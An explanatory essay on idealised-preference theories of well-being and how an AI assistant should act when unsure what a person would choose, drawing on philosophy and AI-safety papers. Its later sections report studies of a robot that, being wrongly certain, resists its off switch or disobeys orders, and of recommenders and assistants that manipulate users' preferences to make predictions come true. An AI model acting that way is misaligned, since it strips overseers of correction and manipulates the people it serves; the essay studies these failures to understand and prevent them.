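In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith held that what someone has reason to do depends on what a fully rational version of them would want them to do, and that all fully rational agents would agree about what to do in any given circumstances. If he is right, an AI needs to know little more than Fred's circumstances, including his tastes, and what any fully rational agent would want done in them. Nobody has observed a fully rational agent, so Smith relied on indirect evidence that moral argument tends to bring people's views closer together. The online Deliberative Polls give that only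 mixed support. Smith accepted that if fully rational agents would not agree, there would be no reasons of this kind for the AI to find.

### Velleman: facts come in some form or other

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objected that facts have to reach a person in words, pictures or some other form, and that the form can affect what he wants. Fred might accept an operation after reading in a table that it kills one patient in a hundred, but refuse it after spending an afternoon with the family of a patient who died. If he knew the figure in both cases, neither experience would mislead him about the risk.

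Brandt's requirement that the facts be vivid doesn't settle the matter, because an afternoon with a patient whom the operation cured would also be vivid. Sobel (2009) suggests accuracy as a better standard, so that the right presentation is the one that gives Fred the truest idea of what each option would be like for him. This rules out a film that makes a 1 per cent risk feel like an even chance. It helps less in choosing between two honest presentations, since there is no obvious fact about how frightening a 1 per cent risk ought to feel.

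The objection doesn't apply when the way the facts are presented wouldn't change the person's choice. If Fred would refuse the operation after every accurate presentation, an AI can report that an informed Fred would refuse, just as an employer can learn something from workers who make the same pension choice whatever the default. If Fred's choice would depend on the presentation, the AI can only report what he would choose after each one.

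### Sobel: too many lives to compare

To advise Fred about his whole life, his informed self would have to understand every life he could lead. Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no one could do this. Reading descriptions isn't enough if parts of a life make sense only to someone who has lived it. But if the informed Fred lives each life in turn, he brings memories of the earlier lives into the later ones. In Sobel's example, someone who has already had several first kisses can't experience another as a person who has never been kissed.

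The alternative is to erase Fred's memory before each life, and perhaps restore all the memories at the end. Each life then feels as it should while he is living it. But Fred may judge a life excellent while living it, and the Fred of another life may judge it wasted when he remembers it later. According to Gwern's online summary of the argument, *Against utilitarianism*, the account then needs a rule for combining these verdicts, which full information does not supply.

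Stephen Campbell replied that the ranking can be rough. He has the informed self compare lives two at a time and award points, and he argued that small errors don't matter because people also compare ice creams imprecisely. Anton Tupa denied that the judge has to take up the viewpoint of each life. He argued that knowing the facts about a life may be enough to assess it. Gwern added that almost any method of moral judgment would fail a standard that allowed no mistakes.

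These replies work well for lives that differ greatly. Nobody needs to live through thirty years in prison to rank it below thirty years in a job they enjoy. The replies work less well for close comparisons, and there would be many of them. Just ten two-way choices produce 523,776 pairs of lives. A computer could handle that many pairs, but for each one it would have to predict how a Fred who understood both lives would rank them, and if Sobel is right, no version of Fred could understand both lives in some pairs.

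### Rosati: a stranger's advice

Suppose Fred freely tells his friends about their faults and has little idea how much this hurts. To understand his situation fully, his informed self has to grasp what the friends feel, which takes empathy that Fred lacks. This informed self may then want Fred to be gentler. In a 1995 paper, Connie Rosati asked why Fred should care, since a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about, and his informed self has come to care about different things. In a review of her paper, *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Norlin (1995) compares Fred to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of himself would want it.

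Rosati also doubted that such an adviser is possible, because fully appreciating a life of close attention to others takes a different sort of person from fully appreciating a life of cheerful obtuseness. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so "chameleon-like", in Norlin's phrase, that they would have no personality left with which to prefer either. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine.

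One reply is that people care about what they are like as well as what they get. Beaulieu argued in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997) that a person's ideals are part of their motivation. If Fred already wishes he were kinder, the advice of a kinder Fred draws on something he cares about now. This is persuasive, but it doesn't help if Fred is content to be blunt.

Norlin suggests instead that the adviser know everything Fred is capable of knowing, and no more. This adviser would be recognisable as Fred, and a predictor would have some chance of predicting him correctly. But his advice may rest on ignorance of things Fred is unable to appreciate, such as how his friends feel.

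In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who also co-wrote *Claude's Constitution*, points out that no human brain could hold full information. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that aren't conscious, and it can't explain why to him, except to say that they are a bit like happiness. It tells him that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether this larger mind has seen something he would treasure or no longer represents his values.

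### When becoming ideal removes the wish

Suppose Fred wants a blood test to find out whether he has an inherited disease. A fully informed Fred would already know, so he would not want the test. If what is good for Fred is whatever he would want for himself when fully informed, then the test would do him no good, which is absurd. Robert Shope named this the conditional fallacy in 1978. It arises whenever making the "if" part of a claim true would change the thing the claim is about.

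An AI could easily make this mistake. If someone tells it to do what Fred would have wanted after careful thought, and it predicts that a thoughtful Fred would need no help with thinking, it might conclude that he doesn't want any help now.

Railton's adviser avoids the problem. The informed Fred doesn't need a blood test himself, but he can want the actual, uninformed Fred to have one. To get the right answer, the AI must ask what the informed Fred would want done in the actual Fred's position.

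But the adviser's improvements could also distort his attitude to the person he is advising. Sobel suggested in 1994 that an informed self might feel such contempt for the ordinary self that it wished him dead, somewhat as a person might dread living with severe brain damage. Gwern dismisses this as attributing human weaknesses to an ideal judge. But the adviser is supposed to be Fred, who has human weaknesses. Anyone who removes the contempt because it would lead to bad advice is using a standard of good advice that did not come from the adviser.

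### Enoch: why idealise at all?

David Enoch pressed that last point against all such accounts in *Why Idealize?* (2005). Someone who wants to know the time has reason to check their watch's battery, because the watch might be wrong. If the watch's reading determined what time it was, it could never be wrong, and there would be no reason to check the battery. For Brandt and Railton, only Fred's informed desires make an option good for him. Enoch asked why they then use his informed desires rather than his actual ones. If the purpose is to get more plausible answers, they seem to rely on some other idea of what is good for him.

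Sobel answers that the aim is to get right what each option would be like. In a careful test of which ice cream Fred likes best, researchers would have him rinse his mouth between flavours so that he tastes each one as it is, and they needn't have a favourite in mind for him. Similarly, a woman whose sweetheart differs greatly from the man she imagines doesn't really want to marry him as he is. Sobel also points out that a highly idealised person would be an odd choice for someone rigging a test to give the answers they already believe, since critics complain that nobody can know much about what such a person would want.

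Enoch was not persuaded, and he responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's answer justifies telling Fred where the diamond is or letting him taste the ice cream, but it justifies making him calmer or more generous only if he needs those qualities to understand the options. Sobel also accepts that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it can't produce an accurate forecast, and he had argued earlier that it can't produce one for whole lives.

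### The same facts in two orders

Suppose Fred inherits $50,000. He can use it to save his brother's café from closing or give it to a charity that protects children from malaria. On a scale from 0 (sure he should help his brother) to 100 (sure he should give to the charity), he starts at 50.

Two books are relevant to Fred's decision. One is by a doctor on a malaria ward, and the other is the memoir of a man who gave his money to strangers and lost his family. Everything in both is true. Reading either book moves Fred 20 points towards its side if he is undecided or already leans that way, but only 10 if he leans the other way, because he then reads it more critically.

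| | Doctor's book first | Memoir first |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 50 | 50 |
| After the first book | 70 | 30 |
| After both books | 60 | 40 |
| After rereading both in the same order | 70 | 30 |

Fred gives the money to the charity in one case and to his brother in the other, although he has learned exactly the same facts in both. Rereading makes the two versions of Fred differ even more.

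Treating his critical reading as a bias and removing it would not settle his choice. If each book always moved him 20 points, he would end at 50 in either order, fully informed and still undecided. It also isn't clear that he has made a mistake. After reading about the ward, he might reasonably think that a family quarrel matters less than he had supposed. To call this a bias, someone has to say how far the memoir ought to have moved him, and an account that defines his good by his informed wishes provides no independent standard for judging that.

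Carlsmith argues that this problem is general. There are many ways to make a person better informed. These may lead to different values, and each resulting self may have an equal claim to be the ideal one. Someone has to choose which method counts, and he finds no neutral way to do so.

Requiring full information isn't enough, because both Freds have read both books. Asking the actual Fred which order he prefers may not help either, because he may have no view or be as torn about how to decide as he is about the money. Even if he has a view, it could be wrong by his own standards, and it is unclear why his wishes about method should overrule his wishes about his brother.

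The remaining possibility is to ask an ideal Fred, but the Fred who read the doctor's book first will probably be glad he did, since it led him to what he now thinks is the right decision. The Fred who read the memoir first will probably be just as glad. Carlsmith observes that even someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips could look back on the process as enlightenment. Fred could guard against such sudden changes by moving in small steps and approving each one before taking the next. But this would not make the two Freds agree, because each could approve every step he took.

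Carlsmith considers two hopeful replies. The ideal selves may converge, perhaps after reading far more than two books, or they may disagree about a lot but still agree about enough. He is confident that none of his remotely plausible ideal selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, and both Freds would presumably refuse to spend the $50,000 on lottery tickets. If an AI found that Fred would give the same answer after every reasonable order of reading, it would have a good basis for saying what an informed Fred would choose.

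The AI would have less justification for reporting that 70 per cent of the orders lead to the charity, because someone would first have to decide how much weight to give each order. A record of Fred's reading habits might show which order he would probably have followed, but not which one should count.

Carlsmith concludes that picking one ideal self as the authority is a choice that partly creates the person's values, even if every ideal self agrees. One of his friends was distressed that his ideal self might be a villain like Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self and the parts of himself that led to it. On this view, an accurate prediction of what Fred's ideal self would choose is another fact for Fred to consider, and he may still choose differently.

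### Experiences that nobody can describe in advance

Fred can learn a good deal about malaria from a book, but some things may be impossible to learn that way. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that nobody can know what it is like to be a parent before becoming one. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative because it teaches people something they could not have learned in any other way. It can also be personally transformative, meaning that it changes what they value, so someone who loved parties may come to prefer evenings at home.

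Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), similarly distinguish preferences that change because people learn more about something they already want from preferences that change fundamentally. A predictor that treats a fundamental change as the result of learning will mistake new values for a better understanding of the old ones.

When a person's values change, there may be no stable standard for judging a choice. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines a man who will prefer being single if he marries and being married if he stays single. This is a serious case of what Yudkowsky calls muddle. Predicting both reactions would not show which life is better for him.

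Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, applies Paul's argument to AI. He assumes that the AI has no biases and draws correct conclusions from whatever data there are, but he claims that the data needed for transformative choices don't exist. To work out whether Fred should have a child, the AI would need to know how much he would value being a parent, and no record of his life so far contains that.

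Parents can tell Fred how much they value parenthood, but Villiger doubts that the AI could convert their answers to Fred's scale. Decision theorists measure value on scales that have no natural zero or unit. If Ann puts parenthood at 80 on her scale, Fred can't tell what that would be on his. Two shared points would make conversion possible, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but Villiger thinks that people have no such points in common. Asking parents to choose from a list running from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked" is easier, but Fred may understand the words differently, and people don't value parenthood only because they like it.

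If people can't know beforehand what parenthood will be worth to them, the AI can't learn it from who chooses to have children either.

### Is other people's testimony enough?

The AI can avoid part of this problem by letting people make the comparison themselves. Suppose it finds 100 parents who closely resembled Fred before they had children, and 80 of them say they prefer their present lives to their earlier ones. The AI can count those answers without converting Ann's scale into Fred's, and they are evidence of what Fred would say in the same position. But it still has to convert between scales to calculate whether having a child is a good bet, because that also depends on how much better off the 80 are and how much worse off the other 20 are.

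The answers may also be misleading because the 100 people chose to have children, and so may have been better suited to it than Fred is. Parents who love their children may also find it hard to say, or even think, that they would rather not have had them. Researchers could check for some of this with long-running surveys that include people before and after a birth.

Villiger also objects that the prediction would not be based on Fred's own values. The AI might know how often he watches videos of babies and how he writes about his friends' children. But to predict from this how he would value parenthood, it needs a general rule, such as that people who watch more of these videos enjoy being parents more, and it has to learn that rule from other people. It could instead learn a rule from Fred alone, such as that he tends to enjoy the things he writes about warmly. That rule would come from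 experiences unlike parenthood, so there is little reason to trust it here.

This objection, like the complaint that statistics about other people fail to respect a patient, is weak against the prediction itself but stronger against using it to make the decision. Villiger argues that even an accurate forecast would leave Fred alienated from the person he might become, and that talking to a digital twin of himself as a parent would help no more than talking to a real parent who was once like him. A forecast also doesn't determine how much weight to give Fred's current values relative to those he would hold afterwards.

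Testimony helps with parenthood, emigration, serious illness and many other experiences that change what people value, because so many people have been through them. But nobody has ever been fully informed. If becoming fully informed would itself be a transformative experience, as Carlsmith's example of a galaxy-sized mind suggests, an AI would have no testimony or records of it to learn from. Villiger's claim that the data don't exist is therefore much harder to answer about full information than about the case he uses to illustrate it.

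### What would a perfect predictor leave open?

Suppose an AI could say what Fred would choose in any possible circumstances that someone described completely. The table shows how far this ability would answer each objection.

| Objection | What the AI could report | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Velleman: presentation | Fred's choice after each presentation | Which presentation counts when they lead to different choices |
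| Sobel: too many lives | His ranking of the lives that one person can understand together | How to rank the others |
| Rosati: a stranger's advice | How far the adviser's concerns differ from Fred's | Why Fred should defer to the adviser |
| Conditional fallacy | What the informed Fred would want for the actual one | Whether the adviser's attitude to him is a fair one |
| Enoch: why idealise? | Nothing that bears on it | Why informed wishes should have authority |
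| Carlsmith: many ideal selves | The result of every order of learning | Which result to follow |
| Villiger: missing data | How Fred would feel after the change | How to weigh his present values against his later ones |

Better prediction would help most in answering Villiger's objection, and it would help a good deal with Velleman's and Sobel's when the options differ greatly. It would not help answer Enoch's. For Carlsmith's, it would mainly show how much the ideal selves disagree. Avoiding the conditional fallacy requires asking a better question, which someone could do today.

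In the two-box case, the AI could stop at the middle column, because Fred chooses B however he learns where the diamond is. In the $50,000 case, it would report that one informed version of Fred gives the money to the charity and another gives it to his brother, and Fred could then decide which to follow.

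## What should an AI do when it is unsure what the person would have chosen?

Leaving the decision about the $50,000 to Fred works because he is there to ask and has some time. An assistant often has to act for someone it can't reach, or has so many small decisions to make that asking about each would be a nuisance. It could ask anyway, act on its best guess, hold back, or use only predictions about a version of the person very like the present one.

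### Asking before acting

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to study asking a person for permission. A robot has a plan to do something for a human but isn't sure she would want it. The robot can go ahead without her permission, switch itself off, or tell her the plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth +10 to her and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once yields 2 on average (6 minus 4), and switching itself off yields 0. If the robot waits and she always judges correctly, she allows the action only when it is good, so waiting yields 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfect judge is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better if the robot is unsure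 whether the action is good or bad. Such a robot has a reason to leave its off switch working even if nobody programmed it to.

Real people make mistakes. If she errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4, which is also the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts. When a mistake loses as much as a success gains, the robot does better by deferring only if the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong. If the robot were 90 per cent confident, it would act without her if her error rate were above 10 per cent. Acting without the human is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

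Assuming a constant error rate probably exaggerates the harm people's mistakes do, because people err most often when the options are close in value, and those mistakes do little harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs in this way, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of human error.

The same arithmetic applies when an AI defers to a patient's family. Surrogates correctly predict patients' treatment wishes about 68 per cent of the time, so their error rate, e, is about 0.32. If the AI is 60 per cent confident, deferring is better than acting, with a value of 2.8 compared with 2. At 70 per cent confidence, acting is slightly better, with a value of 4 compared with 3.8.

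A gap that small should not determine who decides, and in any case the game includes only results, not a person's right to make the decision. Predicting that Fred would agree is not the same as getting his agreement, so an AI may have to ask him even when it is more likely to be right than he is.

The game also assumes that asking has no downside. If each interruption lowers the payoff by 1, an AI that is 90 per cent confident gains nothing by consulting even a perfect judge. If an assistant asked Fred about every cup of coffee, the questions would soon annoy him more than an occasional wrong drink would.

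### When the model of the person is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the robot defers because it is uncertain, so a robot that is wrongly certain has no reason to defer. Suppose a programming error leaves the robot sure that the action is worth +10. It then expects 10 from acting and 10 − 10e from waiting, and it treats any attempt to switch it off as the human's mistake. Carey points out that people want an off switch precisely for cases where the designers got something wrong. He would prefer obedience to depend on one small, verified part of the program, but he shows that simple versions of this also have problems, such as that the robot might avoid situations in which anyone could switch it off.

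A model can also be wrong by leaving something out. Suppose Fred sends a robot to his brother's slow, expensive café for coffee every morning. If the robot's model covers only price and time, each order looks like a mistake, and the robot will buy the coffee somewhere else. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) found in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that robots whose models are missing features obey less than they should, while robots whose models include extra, irrelevant features obey more.

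Milli and colleagues also suggest checking how a robot responds to a person's first order. A robot that uses one common method of estimating preferences should nearly always obey that order, because it has no other evidence yet. If it tends to overrule first orders, its model of the person's preferences has probably left something out. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model serves an imperfectly rational person better than a blindly obedient one would. But since no model is perfect, they recommend erring towards obedience for now.

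In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) adds two more reasons an AI might not defer. It might not value learning, or it might value learning but be unsure that it will learn what people prefer.

Even a correct model and a rational human may not be enough if the AI and the human each know something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the old or the new kind. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code in each case.

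| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?", the user's best policy is to say yes only on version 2.0, and the average result is 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. But if it told her which kind of code it had, she could allow exactly the two good combinations, and the average would be 2.

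Asking for permission works much better when the AI also gives the person the relevant facts. Fred asks for box A because he doesn't know the diamond is in box B. If the AI tells him before asking, he will choose B, and nobody has to predict what a better-informed Fred would choose.

Asking is less informative when a person can't compare the options. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to such cases, which can arise because people's reasoning is limited or they judge by several standards at once. If Fred can't rank law and philosophy, his answer may not reveal a preference he already had. On Ruth Chang's view, there is still a good reason to ask him, because he can settle the matter by committing to one of them in his answer.

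### Distant predictions as vetoes

Yudkowsky thinks a human helper should accept a friend's informed refusal, but he does not want a very powerful machine to simply follow orders. He imagines a genie that warns Fred his wish is dangerous, then grants it because Fred tells it to stop arguing. If the wish kills Fred, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting it and shooting him.

Under his alternative, the AI would rely on distant predictions more readily to prevent things than to bring them about. It should "be conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" If it predicts that our remote future selves will prize cheesecake, it should not fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. One reason is that preventing a single outcome leaves most others possible, whereas bringing one about may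 rule out the rest. When spread is high, the AI should keep options open. If spread and muddle together become too great, a young AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

The rule can do harm when doing nothing is also harmful. Suppose acting on a prediction has a value of 10 if the prediction is right and −10 if it is wrong, while doing nothing has a value of −6 because an illness gets worse. Acting is then better on average whenever the prediction has more than a 20 per cent chance of being right. An AI that waited for 90 per cent confidence would make many patients worse off.

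Someone also has to decide what counts as doing nothing. If Fred is unconscious with pneumonia, a prediction that he would hate being on a ventilator is a reason not to start one, but a prediction that he would hate to die of a treatable infection is a reason not to withhold it. Asking which mistake people could undo is usually more useful. Doctors can start a ventilator and stop it later, but they can't reverse his death. Still, if he would have refused the ventilator, every day on it goes against his wishes.

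Waiting can also remove options. Fred can leave his $50,000 in the bank while he thinks, but if his brother's café closes in the meantime, he can no longer use the money to save it.

### Short hypotheticals

Stuart Armstrong's forum post *One-step hypothetical preferences* proposes using only predictions that stay close to the actual person. At any moment, people think of only a few of the preferences they could express. A friend's question, an email or something on television can bring others to mind. Armstrong would have an AI estimate how a person would judge after each of many such prompts. Each prompt must be short and the first in some brief period, such as a week, so that it changes the person as little as possible. The prompts would be hypothetical, because nobody could deliver them all.

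Some of the prompts would raise questions the person has never considered, such as what rights Neanderthals should have if someone discovered a living tribe. Armstrong calls these one-step hypotheticals and describes them as the first tentative step of coherent extrapolated volition, because they concern what the present person would think of a new problem, not what a cleverer version of that person would think. Researchers could also test them with randomised experiments, but they could not test predictions about fifty years of growth this way.

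Armstrong expects the answers to contradict one another, depending on the wording, the timing and who asks. Fred might say no to "being kept alive by a machine" and yes to "help with breathing while the antibiotics work". Armstrong thinks the pattern of contradictions contains information, but he leaves open how to resolve them. As with different presentations of the facts, an AI can rely on an answer that stays the same under every fair description. If the answer changes, the AI should not pick one description and treat the answer it produces as Fred's decision.

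One reader of the post worried that people might answer a strange question at random and then stick to that answer to stay consistent. Armstrong replied that this doesn't matter because the AI won't actually ask the questions. It won't ask most of them, but it has to ask some to check its estimates, and the experiments on choice blindness suggest that an answer a person has accepted can affect their later choices.

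Short hypotheticals also can't correct faults that take years to outgrow. A week of questions might not reveal that Fred's plan to kill Steve comes from hatred. Making the steps longer, or starting each one from the result of the last, would bring back the problems of distant predictions.

### Predictions that change what people want

An assistant that talks to Fred every day also affects what he wants, and this can make its predictions come true. None of these policies account for that influence.

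Sharadin's *Predicting and Preferring* explains how this happens with systems that recommend music or videos. If a recommender predicts that Fred likes jazz, it plays him more jazz. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, so Fred comes to like jazz more, and the prediction becomes more accurate without the recommender learning anything about him.

The usual measures of accuracy don't detect when a recommender has changed a person's taste. Suppose Fred would at first choose jazz 60 per cent of the time, and the recommender gives jazz a probability of 60 per cent. Its average Brier score is 0.24. After months of recommended jazz, he chooses it 90 per cent of the time, and the recommender now gives it a probability of 90 per cent. The recommender is perfectly calibrated both times, but its Brier score has improved to 0.09. This record would look excellent but would be a poor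 guide to what Fred would have chosen without the recommender.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied when machine learning exploits this opportunity. They simulated a recommender whose choices affected its users' interests. They then added a second layer of training, which repeatedly replaced the worst of several recommenders with copies of the best. This made users' interests change earlier, faster and further, because the second layer could reward a recommender for changes in its users that the ordinary training ignored. The simulation shows that a change in training can increase the effect even when the stated goal stays the same. It doesn't show how large the effect is in real products, because the simulation was simple and Krueger and colleagues built the drift in interests into it.

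Sharadin, whose main concern is medicine, imagines a doctor whose model, Happy Patient, predicts that a patient prefers radiation. When the patient asks for surgery, the doctor brings out gruesome pictures of surgical accidents to protect the model's accuracy score. Sharadin accepts that using a prediction may sometimes change a patient's preference as a side effect, but he thinks it is wrong to change the preference in order to make the prediction accurate. He argues that ethics boards should block trials with patients until developers can show that their models have no incentive to change preferences for this purpose.

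That seems too strict for a model trained once on old records and used only for unconscious patients. Its predictions can't sway those patients, and it gets no reward for swaying anyone else. The concern is much stronger for an assistant that talks with people for years and is repeatedly retrained on their reactions.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting how a recommender would change its users before deployment, and penalising changes outside a safe range. One possible safe range is how users would have changed without the recommender. That is also a counterfactual, but researchers can test predictions of it for groups by withholding the recommender from a random sample of people.

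### Which version of the person should an assistant serve?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) adapts the standard mathematical model of an agent acting over time so that the agent's actions can change what the person wants. Each action can then have several values, one for each state of mind the person might be in.

In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if he saw some, he would become a believer and want more. The first showing scores −100 by his original standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards, so the total after three showings is +100. An assistant that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

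Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals for an assistant and find a flaw in every one. The table shows six of them.

| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The assistant makes Bob a believer |
| The person's at the end | Any manipulation is acceptable if it leaves him satisfied |
| The person's at the start | If Bob already believes, the assistant keeps him that way |
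| Those he would have had without the assistant | It can't help him improve on them |
| Those of one self chosen as correct | Someone has to choose which self |
| Those of every self he could become | Often the assistant can do nothing |

An assistant that serves a person's original self can still change that person. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. If the assistant follows his original preferences, it will push him into that life, and he will come to wish it hadn't.

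Having the assistant consider only the immediate result of each action is less safe than it might seem. Clickbait, for example, works immediately, and the assistant must look further ahead to account for the trust it destroys.

Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition as serving a single self, the one chosen as correct. Their own proposal, the last in the table, allows the assistant to influence someone only if every self the person could become would find the overall result at least as good as if the assistant had done nothing. This resembles Yudkowsky's veto but is stricter, and it has the same drawback. In Bob's case, it would require the assistant to do nothing.

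These examples assume that the assistant already knows all of the person's possible preferences and how they would change, so better prediction would not remove the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers could apply to a change for the better. For example, Bob might dislike his first few sessions of therapy and later be glad of them, and most people would approve of encouraging him to go.

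### Aiming for legitimate change

Keeping people's preferences fixed is not a sensible alternative. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, argues that people keep meeting situations they had no view about, and that forming a view is itself a change in values. The new view need not replace an old value. For example, someone who thinks honesty means not saying false things may come to think it also rules out misleading people with true statements.

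In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose judging an AI by how it affects the development of people's preferences. They want that development to be coherent, grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation and endorsed by the person on reflection. They also want it to leave people better able to act when uncertain.

These standards would rule out a lot, including Bob's new beliefs, which he would endorse but which would fail the test of evidence. The standards help less with Fred's two books about giving money away. Both are true, and he will probably endorse the result whichever he reads first. An assistant that recommends the doctor's book first could satisfy every standard on the list and still decide where the $50,000 goes. It could reduce its influence by telling Fred that the order may matter and letting him pick, if he has a preference.

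### Matching the policy to the distance

An assistant can usually act on its prediction when a person faces the same choice again. If it brings Fred coffee when he wanted tea, he can correct it, and the mistake does little harm. It should ask him when the stakes are high enough to justify the interruption. It should also occasionally offer him something different, so that its record of his choices doesn't just reflect what it usually offers.

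Asking Fred is more useful after an ordinary change of circumstance, because his record is less relevant. If the AI can't reach him, it can combine what similar people chose with predictions of how he would answer a few short questions. If the two conflict, it should prefer the option he could most easily reverse.

When Fred lacks information, the AI should give it to him and then ask. If he is unconscious, it can estimate what he would say after each of several accurate presentations of the facts, and tell his family whether the answers agree. The family or the doctors then have to decide, without treating a predicted yes as consent.

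A prediction about a much-changed Fred should at most give the AI a reason to pause, or to avoid something that nearly every plausible later self would regret. The AI should not steer him towards the self it has predicted. If his brother's café is about to close, the AI's predictions aren't good enough to justify spending the money for him, but it can make sure he knows the closing date.
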